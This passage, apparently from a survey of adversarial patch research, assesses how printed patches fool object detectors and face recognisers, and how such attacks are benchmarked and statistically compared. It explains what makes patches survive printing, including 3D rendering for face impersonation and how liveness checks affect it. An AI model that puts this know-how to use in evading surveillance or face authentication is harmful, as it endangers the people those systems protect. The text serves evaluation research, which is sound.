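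Success with any label is also weaker evidence that the optimised pattern works. Detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, so they may just have been labelling colourful shapes. Photographs of unoptimised prints with the same shapes and colours would show how often this happens, but the collection has none.

The photographs provide little evidence about steep angles. Three annotators judged the angles by eye and put only 15 pictures above 45 degrees. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the chosen label on that detector 21% of the time when they faced the camera and 16% of the time at moderate angles. The rate was zero at steep angles, but it was based on only nine photographs.

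### Bright and coloured light indoors

Volunteers' photographs mix all these conditions, but a laboratory can vary them separately. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used a fixed indoor scene with objects such as a bottle, a cup, a plant and a tennis racket. Their main patch was the kind Lee and Kolter developed, which suppresses detections elsewhere in the picture. They printed it on ordinary paper, varied one condition at a time and tried to reproduce each change digitally.

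Tilt had similar effects in both versions. The patch worked at rotations of up to about 40 degrees around two axes but stopped working beyond about 20 degrees around the third. In digital tests, it stopped affecting the tennis racket when it was more than about 400 pixels away.

Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and gradually turned up the light. When the picture became overexposed, the printed patch stopped working, and the detector did as well as it did without a patch. Changing the brightness digitally had no such effect. The printed patch probably failed because an overexposed camera records different bright colours as the same maximum value, which erases part of the pattern. Automatic exposure would usually reduce this problem, so the result applies mainly to cameras that can't adjust quickly enough.

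Digital and real results also differed under coloured light. The researchers lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small network to find the digital colour change that matched it best. In one example, the detector's mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the digital test made the patch look much stronger than it was. A method like REAP's, which adjusts only brightness and contrast, wouldn't reproduce the colour change.

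### Vehicles seen from above

Printed patches have failed most clearly in aerial photography. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, put patches on a Jeep and on the ground in the Californian desert and filmed them from a drone. They had computed the patches on four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on overhead images. In digital tests, the larger patch cut mAP from 0.45 to zero on one model and from 0.71 to 0.02 on another. But in 22 drone videos, some with printed patches in the scene and some without, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

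They suspect that scale was the main cause. One set of training images came from satellites and showed 30 cm of ground per pixel, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square of ground 48 m wide. The printed patch was 1.2 m wide, or 40 times smaller. The drone flew much lower than a satellite, which reduced the mismatch in pixels, but these patches stopped working after even slight changes in size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect.

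Only one of the patches was computed with random transformations, the usual protection against this problem. It was trained at sizes between half and twice the original and did no better in the desert. But at the satellite images' scale, even half size is 24 m on the ground, so all the training sizes were far larger than the print.

Hartnett and colleagues also photographed the prints close up with a phone. The detector reported many false objects on them, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A patch fills much of the picture in a close-up, as it did in training, which supports the explanation based on scale.

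Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had more success with a print of similar size:

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main print | 1.2 × 1.2 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m, on the car's roof |
| Camera height | Mostly about 120 m | 40 m and 60 m |
| Images used to compute the patch | Public overhead collections | Photographs of the places to be attacked |
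| Patch size in training | Fixed in pixels, with one exception | Scaled to match the print |
| Aim of the loss | Raise the detector's total error | Lower the highest objectness score |
| Result | No visible effect from the drone | Objectness below 0.4 in the published examples, from above 0.9 |

Several things differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The lower camera must have helped, but the patches also failed in the closer shots in the desert videos, so distance alone is not a good explanation. Matching the patch's size in training to the size of the print probably mattered more. Du and colleagues also had an easier task, because they were hiding cars in one chosen place that they could photograph beforehand.

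#### The 2026 aerial study

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. For printed patches, it reports the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it. On a side street, this ratio was between 0.197 and 0.343 for the roof patch and 0.429 or 0.748 for the strips. In a car park, the ratios for the roof patch were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746.

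The ratio compares a car's average detection score with and without the patch, so it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.3 means an average score of 0.27, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually miss the car. A ratio of 0.746 means an average score of 0.67, and the detector would usually still report it.

The caption of the printed-results table cites Du and colleagues, and both papers describe the same two scenes, camera heights and print sizes, so these results don't count as a second, independent success to weigh against the desert failure.

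The study concludes that the strips were the better attack digitally and the roof patch the better one in print, but this reversal depends on the measure. In digital tests without weather effects in training, the strips lowered objectness by 85.51% and the roof patch by 72.59%. However, mAP was 7.46% with the strips and 5.98% with the roof patch, so by that measure the roof patch was already the stronger attack in digital tests. The roof patch also has a practical advantage because it moves with the car, while strips on the ground only work if the car stays in the right place.

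The finding about weather has the same problem. The study reports that adding simulated rain, fog and snow during training made the patches weaker. Patches trained this way reduced objectness less, but they also gave lower mAP in all six comparisons, which suggests stronger attacks. The two measures can disagree because mAP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes by confidence, not only on how far the scores fall.

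### Why some printed tests have high success rates

Some printed attacks described earlier succeeded in more than 90% of frames or photographs, but success rates in the volunteers' photographs were much lower. The best-supported explanation is the size of the patch in the picture. When Faster R-CNN's own patches covered less than 10% of the volunteers' photographs, the detector reported the chosen label 15% of the time. When they covered 10% to 20%, it did so in all nine photographs. For SSD's patches, the rate rose from 1% to 41% over the same two ranges, with 22 photographs in the larger range. These samples are small, but the pasted patches show the same trend.

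Physical size and distance matter mainly because they determine how large the patch is in the picture. Through the same camera, the 24 cm patch that Yan and colleagues tested at 1 m would look as wide as the 1.2 m desert patch at 5 m, but the drone was usually more than 100 m away. A longer lens or a higher-resolution camera can partly offset the distance, so reports of printed tests need to give the patch's width in pixels as well as the distance in metres.

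The evidence on viewing angle is less consistent. A moderate tilt had little effect in the volunteers' photographs and in the indoor laboratory, but the results for steep angles in the reconstructed scenes contradict one another. Lighting can make a large difference, but many tests of printed patches, including that of Sharif and colleagues, were run indoors, which avoids the problem.

The effect of selection is harder to measure because nobody has tested the same prints under both selected and unselected conditions. Shapira and colleagues filmed two toy cars, and Wei and colleagues reported only some of their subjects. A researcher who chooses the object, the distance and the room can make all the conditions favourable at once. The volunteers had no reason to do this, so their lower rates are a better guide to an uncontrolled setting.

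### Faces in a simulator and in front of a camera

Tests of face patches usually involve a handful of people in one room, with different printers, lights and cameras in each study. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) proposes a simulator in which every attack can face the same conditions. It has four steps:

1. A program builds a 3D face from a single photograph, with a shape and a texture (the colours on its surface).
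2. It replaces part of the texture with the patch.
3. It renders the face from chosen viewpoints and under chosen lights.
4. It gives the pictures to the recogniser and records how often the attack succeeds.

The simulated face has to keep the person's identity as well as look realistic. Suppose the match threshold is 0.4, and a real photograph of a person has a similarity of 0.7 to their stored photograph. If the simulated face reaches only 0.5, a patch that lowers similarity by 0.2 succeeds in the simulator, where the score falls to 0.3, but fails in reality, where it falls only to 0.5. The program therefore builds the 3D face by minimising its differences from the original photograph in both embeddings and pixels.

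The same paper uses the simulator to compute patches, a method it calls Face3DAdv. Earlier attacks mostly moved, rotated and rescaled a flat picture during training, whereas this one also turns the 3D head and changes the light:

minimise over the texture: E[ J(R(shape, texture; V, L)) ]

R is the renderer, V a viewpoint and L a lighting condition. J is the usual loss for impersonation or dodging, based on the distance between embeddings. The optimiser can change either the patch's pixels or, as in GenAP, the latent vector of a face generator. The method concentrates on the viewpoints and lighting conditions most useful to the attack, instead of choosing all of them with equal probability.

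The study compares Face3DAdv with GenAP and with a standard attack trained on flat transformations. In impersonation attacks on ArcFace, Face3DAdv succeeded more consistently as the simulated head tilted up or down by as much as 15 degrees. The study also reports that Face3DAdv improved on earlier methods in tests on real people, and that the simulator approximates physical results well.

The simulated comparison favours Face3DAdv, because only Face3DAdv was trained on the kind of 3D faces used in the test. The tests on real people are therefore better evidence for the method. The simulator also changes only the texture of the face and not its shape, so a pair of glasses becomes a pattern painted on the skin. It cannot reproduce the way real frames sit slightly off the face and shift relative to the eyes when the head turns. Modelling how printing changes colours is not its focus either.

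Testing a complete product avoids these simplifications. Leonenkova and colleagues measured a 56% success rate in 2026 with a phone screen in front of a commercial camera. That figure includes the effects of the camera's own optics and image processing, which a simulator would have to imitate. But a test with five volunteers and one camera can't show how success varies with head angle or lighting, which simulators are well suited to measuring.

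#### What a liveness check changes

Systems that unlock phones or approve payments often include a liveness check, which tries to establish that a real person is in front of the camera and not a photograph, a screen or a mask. Such checks may look for depth, movement or the texture of skin. An impersonator then has to pass two tests:

chance of success = chance of passing the liveness check × chance of a match among those who pass

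If an attacker wearing adversarial glasses passes the liveness check in half of all attempts and is matched to the target in 60% of the attempts that pass, impersonation succeeds 30% of the time. A study that tests only the recogniser would report a rate closer to 60%.

A patch on a real face has an advantage over a printed photograph in liveness checks, because the wearer blinks, moves and has a three-dimensional head. A check could still detect the patch's paper, which doesn't reflect light as skin does, or the screen of a phone held in front of the mouth. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* reports that patches made with Face3DAdv passed a commercial liveness service more reliably than those of earlier methods. An attacker dodging a surveillance camera is less likely to face a liveness check, because there is normally no reason to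 test whether passers-by are live.

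## Baselines, sample sizes and tests under one protocol

Most papers compare a new attack with older ones, so the verdict depends on where the older attacks' scores come from and how many trials produced them. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, the paper on PatchBandit, has a table that sets the published figures of five earlier attacks beside its own result. Its caption states openly that only PatchBandit's figure comes from the paper's own test. Here are two of the earlier rows next to PatchBandit's, with details from the original papers:

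| | DPatch | Patch of Thys and colleagues | PatchBandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in the table | mAP from 65.70% to 0% | AP for people from 100% to 25.5% | 77.5% success |
| Task | Stop YOLO from detecting 20 classes of object | Hide people from YOLOv2 | Lower YOLOv5's confidence in one class |
| Measure | Average over all classes | Comparison with the detector's own output on clean pictures | Share of images in which the confidence falls far enough |
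| Attacker's access | Full | Full | Confidence scores only |
| Patch | 40 × 40 pixels, in a corner | About 40 cm square, on the person | Median of 8.3% of the image, placed by the search |
| Scope | One patch for all images | One patch for all people | One patch per image |
| Test images | Pascal VOC 2007 | INRIA | Not stated |

These figures are not on a common scale. PatchBandit only has to lower the confidence in one class, so a success rate of 77.5% could occur with a high or low mAP.

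Some of the copied figures are also doubtful. The table lists a fall of 43 points, to an AP of 23.2%, for the GAN patch of Lapid and colleagues, but their unpatched AP on that detector was 100%, so the fall was 76.8 points. The table also lists 93% success for Brown and colleagues' printed patch at 1 m, but their paper gives no success rate for printed patches. A third doubtful figure comes from an inconsistency in the original paper. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) describes a see-through sticker for the camera lens that hides stop signs. Its abstract gives 42.27% as the share of signs missed, but its introduction gives the same number as a fall in AP.

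The PatchBandit paper also claims a smaller footprint than the GAN patch of Lapid and colleagues. But its 8.3% figure is a share of the whole image, while their 25% is a share of each person's bounding box. If both figures refer to area, the GAN patch is larger only on people whose box fills more than about a third of the image.

### Copied, reused and retrained baselines

Researchers can copy an older attack's published score, test a patch that its inventors released, or run the older method again to make a new patch. The method of Thys and colleagues has a score of each kind for YOLOv2 on the INRIA photographs. The last column compares each score with an imaginary new attack that lowers mAP to 4%:

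| Source of the baseline | Score | The new attack looks |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure, as the PatchBandit table gives it | 25.5% | 21.5 points better |
| Released patch, tested by Hu and colleagues | 2.13% | 1.9 points worse |
| Method retrained by Huang and colleagues | 5.66% | 1.7 points better |

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper favours the new attack when the new test is easier than the old one. Thys and colleagues kept applying random rotations, rescaling and brightness changes during testing, which probably made their patch look weaker than it would have without them.

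Reusing an older attack's released patch lets researchers put it and a new attack through the same test. The older patch is still at a disadvantage if its inventors computed it for a different detector, size or view, while the new one was made for exactly the test conditions. The older patch had this disadvantage when Yan and colleagues compared it with TriPatch on Faster R-CNN.

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) imported the published patterns of 23 attacks into the driving simulator CARLA and tested them on 48 detectors. They tested every attack under the same weather, distances and camera angles, with 7,200 images per attack in the main test, and added clean and random-noise versions as controls. Their success rate is the relative fall in recall. Most attacks on person detection stayed below 20%, while the best attack on vehicles passed 70%.

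These rates are lower than those in the original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the newer detectors are harder to fool and the simulated views are more varied. Their experiment fairly tests whether the published patterns still work. It is weaker evidence about the methods, because retraining an old method on a current detector might produce a much stronger pattern.

Retraining removes that disadvantage, but the result then depends on how carefully the researchers retrain a method they hope to beat. In the tests of T-SEA, a better training schedule and a smaller training patch accounted for most of the apparent lead over the older attack.

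### Tuning on equal terms

Suppose an old attack succeeds 60% of the time with its default settings and 72% with the best of ten settings, while the same tuning raises a new attack from 65% to 74%. The new attack leads by 14 points if only it is tuned, but by 2 points if both are.

An equal computing budget doesn't prevent unequal tuning. Lapid and colleagues gave every black-box attack the same number of queries, but they tried no more than four settings for any rival, compared with eight for their own method.

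Giving every attack identical settings can also be unfair. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, has a setting for how confidently wrong the model should become. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of image classifiers, sets it to zero because the other attacks have no such control, but notes that an attacker might prefer a larger value. Its conclusions about the attacks therefore apply only to the chosen settings.

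Equal tuning gives each attack the same number of trial settings and the same computation per trial, then uses the setting that works best on a separate set of images. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) applies this idea to the number of updates. One of the attacks it studies transfers best partway through the run, so stopping every attack at the last step would penalise that attack. The paper instead evaluates each image at the step where the attack did best on all the other images.

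Research on image classifiers is closer to common tests than research on patches. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reimplements more than 30 attacks in one framework. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and still found no standard way of evaluating transfer. They think this may have biased earlier assessments.

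### The APDE benchmark

For detectors, the largest set of retrained patches is APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), which Zheng and colleagues built to test 11 defences. It covers 13 attacks and 11 detectors. They ran eight of the attacks on all 11 detectors, which gives 88 patches, and the other five on one or two detectors each, which adds six. With 1,000 images for each of the 94 patches, the dataset has 94,000 images.

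The photographs come from the INRIA and MS COCO test sets, resized or padded to 416 by 416 pixels. Hiding patches go on every labelled person. Some of the 13 attacks are closely related: three are versions of T-SEA with different update rules, and two come from the same paper on adversarial textures. The appearing attack uses pictures without people and tries to make the detector report a person, so a higher AP means a stronger attack. Its patch, computed on YOLOv2, gave false people an AP of 35.43% on that detector but only 1.78% on Mask R-CNN.

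For hiding attacks, each patch faces the detector it was computed on. This table gives the AP for people on clean images and the average under attack, without any defence:

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 92.23% | 4.56% | 87.7 |
| CenterNet | 92.10% | 14.66% | 77.4 |
| SSD | 81.28% | 16.59% | 64.7 |
| YOLOv2 | 82.19% | 21.73% | 60.5 |
| RetinaNet | 96.03% | 25.84% | 70.2 |
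| YOLOv3 | 96.87% | 28.40% | 68.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20% | 28.89% | 68.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 94.36% | 39.97% | 54.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90% | 46.03% | 48.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92% | 46.37% | 50.6 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58% | 65.14% | 30.4 |

SSD has a lower AP under attack than Mask R-CNN, but it also started lower, and Mask R-CNN lost more points. YOLOv7's high score may mean that it resists patches well or that the patches were poorly optimised against it. One patch per attack and detector isn't enough to tell which.

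#### Pixel and generative patches compared

The appendix by Zheng and colleagues plots precision-recall curves for the eight attacks that ran on every detector. The main paper prints average AP for five of them, both without a defence and with defences that locate the patch and blank it out. Three of the defences are shown here:

| Attack | Type of patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
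| Thys and colleagues | Pixels | 33.89% | 52.37% | 74.36% | 72.32% |
| T-SEA | Pixels | 36.57% | 48.79% | 79.21% | 68.03% |
| TC-EGA | Generator, no natural look | 44.41% | 58.75% | 68.20% | 80.16% |
| Lin and colleagues | Diffusion model, natural look | 71.23% | 71.42% | 74.01% | 81.32% |
| Hu and colleagues | GAN, natural look | 73.48% | 73.47% | 81.26% | 80.50% |

On known detectors, the two pixel attacks hid people better than the two natural-looking ones, by 35 to 40 points. They all used the same source photographs and patch placement rules, so this is firmer evidence than a comparison across papers. TC-EGA searches a generator without aiming for a natural picture, and its score is closer to those of the pixel attacks. Aiming for a natural look therefore seems to weaken an attack more than using a generator does.

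Zheng and colleagues stress that defences help less against natural-looking patches. This is partly because those patches do less damage when no defence is used. With SAC or NutNet, people wearing a pixel patch were still harder to detect than people wearing a natural-looking one. Only NAPGuard nearly closed the gap, with the patch of Thys and colleagues at 74.36% and the diffusion patch at 74.01%.

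The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Zheng and colleagues wanted a wide variety of patches for testing defences and did not need to make each attack as strong as possible. They used one dog picture for the GAN attack and one Pomeranian for the diffusion attack, and another subject might have worked better. The collection has no blank or noise patch, so the results do not show how much of the GAN patch's effect comes from covering the person. The white-box design also leaves out transfer, where a generator helped most in the GenAP experiments on faces.

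Two discrepancies add to the doubt. The overall average in the table of detectors is 30.74%, lower than every undefended figure in the table of attacks. If both tables averaged the same eight attacks on the same 11 detectors, the three attacks without printed scores would need a negative AP, so the tables must cover different runs. T-SEA also left Faster R-CNN at 43.67% in this benchmark, compared with 3.08% in its own paper. The harder MS COCO photographs may explain part of the gap. A score from a shared test can be compared with other scores from that test, but it should not be copied into another paper's table.

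### How far chance can move a success rate

Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials of their printed patch for each distance and angle. If 18 of 20 trials succeed, the measured rate is 90%, but the patch's true rate could be well above or below that. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, computed so that the range contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

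( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the measured rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96. For p = 0.9, it gives:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

If a patch succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 53% to 89%. A patch that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials at one distance and 15 of 20 at another may therefore work equally well at both. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 84%. Brown and colleagues used 400 images for each patch size, which keeps the sampling error within about five percentage points.

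This formula doesn't apply to average precision (AP), which depends on the ranking of all the boxes. The usual substitute is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of test images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates AP. This is repeated perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

#### Frames from one video

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. With m frames from each video, the number of independent trials that n frames are worth is roughly:

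n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if frames of the same video are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result.

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues tested their lens sticker on about 500 pictures of stop signs, cut from tens of driving videos. They trained the patch on pictures from other collections, so the test signs were not in the training data. But many of the 500 pictures must show the same sign from slightly different distances. If there were 25 videos with 20 pictures each, and the correlation ρ between pictures from the same video were 0.5, the 500 pictures would be equivalent to 500 / 10.5, or about 48, independent ones. The margin of error for a 42% miss rate would then be about 14 points either way, instead of 4. Researchers can allow for this by bootstrapping whole videos or whole people, which keeps related frames together.

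Physical tests that vary many conditions leave little data for each one. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at three distances, five light levels and a range of angles, and collected 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. This was enough to show that the attacks weaken with distance, but not enough to rank the patches.

### Comparing attacks on the same images

When two attacks face the same photographs, the overall rates leave out useful information. Suppose attack A succeeds on 140 of 200 photographs and attack B on 124, a lead of 8 points. Treated as separate samples, the two rates have a margin of error of about 9 points on their difference, so the lead could be chance. A paired comparison looks at the photographs on which the attacks disagree. Here are two ways to reach the same totals:

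| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 118 | 80 |
| Only A succeeds | 22 | 60 |
| Only B succeeds | 6 | 44 |
| Neither succeeds | 54 | 16 |

McNemar's test is based on the fact that, if the two attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. In that case, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time, so case 1 is good evidence that A is stronger on such photographs. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 44 would occur about 14% of the time, so case 2 is weak evidence.

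Both large benchmarks could support such comparisons, because APDE reuses its source photographs for every hiding patch and PADetBench renders the same views for every attack. However, their main results are averages. If a paper published its result for each image, later researchers could pair those results with their own attack's results on the same images.

### Random seeds and the best patch

Testing a patch on more images measures that patch more precisely, but another run of the same method will produce a different patch. The random seed determines the starting noise, the order of the photographs and the transformations. These invented mAP figures, where lower is stronger, come from five runs of two attacks:

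| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 8% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Old attack | 10% | 11% | 12% | 12% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The new attack is stronger than the old one when their best patches are compared, but weaker on average. If its inventors report the 8% from its best patch and run the old attack only once, they will most likely claim a lead of three or four points.

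Reporting the best patch can be reasonable, since a real attacker would also make several and keep the strongest. But every attack then needs the same number of runs, and the best patch, like the checkpoint, needs to be chosen on images separate from the test set.

Yan and colleagues trained TriPatch with four seeds on YOLOv5 and found similar results each time, but they report no such check for the rival attacks. PatchBandit repeats some settings with different seeds, yet its tables give single values without the spread. In APDE, the patch of Thys and colleagues is 2.7 points ahead of T-SEA, whereas T-SEA's own paper ranks T-SEA higher. With only one patch per detector, a lead that small could come from random variation in training.

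### What a paper needs to state

For other researchers to compare a result with their own, they need:

- the exact target model, with its version, training data and input resolution
- the attacker's access, including any surrogate models and the limit on queries
- the rule for success, with all thresholds, and whether it counts objects, images, frames or people
- the test images, how many there are, how the researchers chose them and what serves as the correct answer
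- the score without a patch and with a blank, noise or ordinary-picture patch in the same place
- the patch's shape, position and size, both as a share of the object and as a share of the image, and whether one patch serves all images
- the number of updates, the batch size, the step size and its schedule, and the random transformations
- the source of every baseline and the number of settings tried for each attack
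- for printed patches, the printer, camera, distances, angles and lighting, the patch's width in pixels, and the number of separate prints, people and videos
- the confidence interval, the number of training runs, the spread between them and the way the researchers chose the final patch
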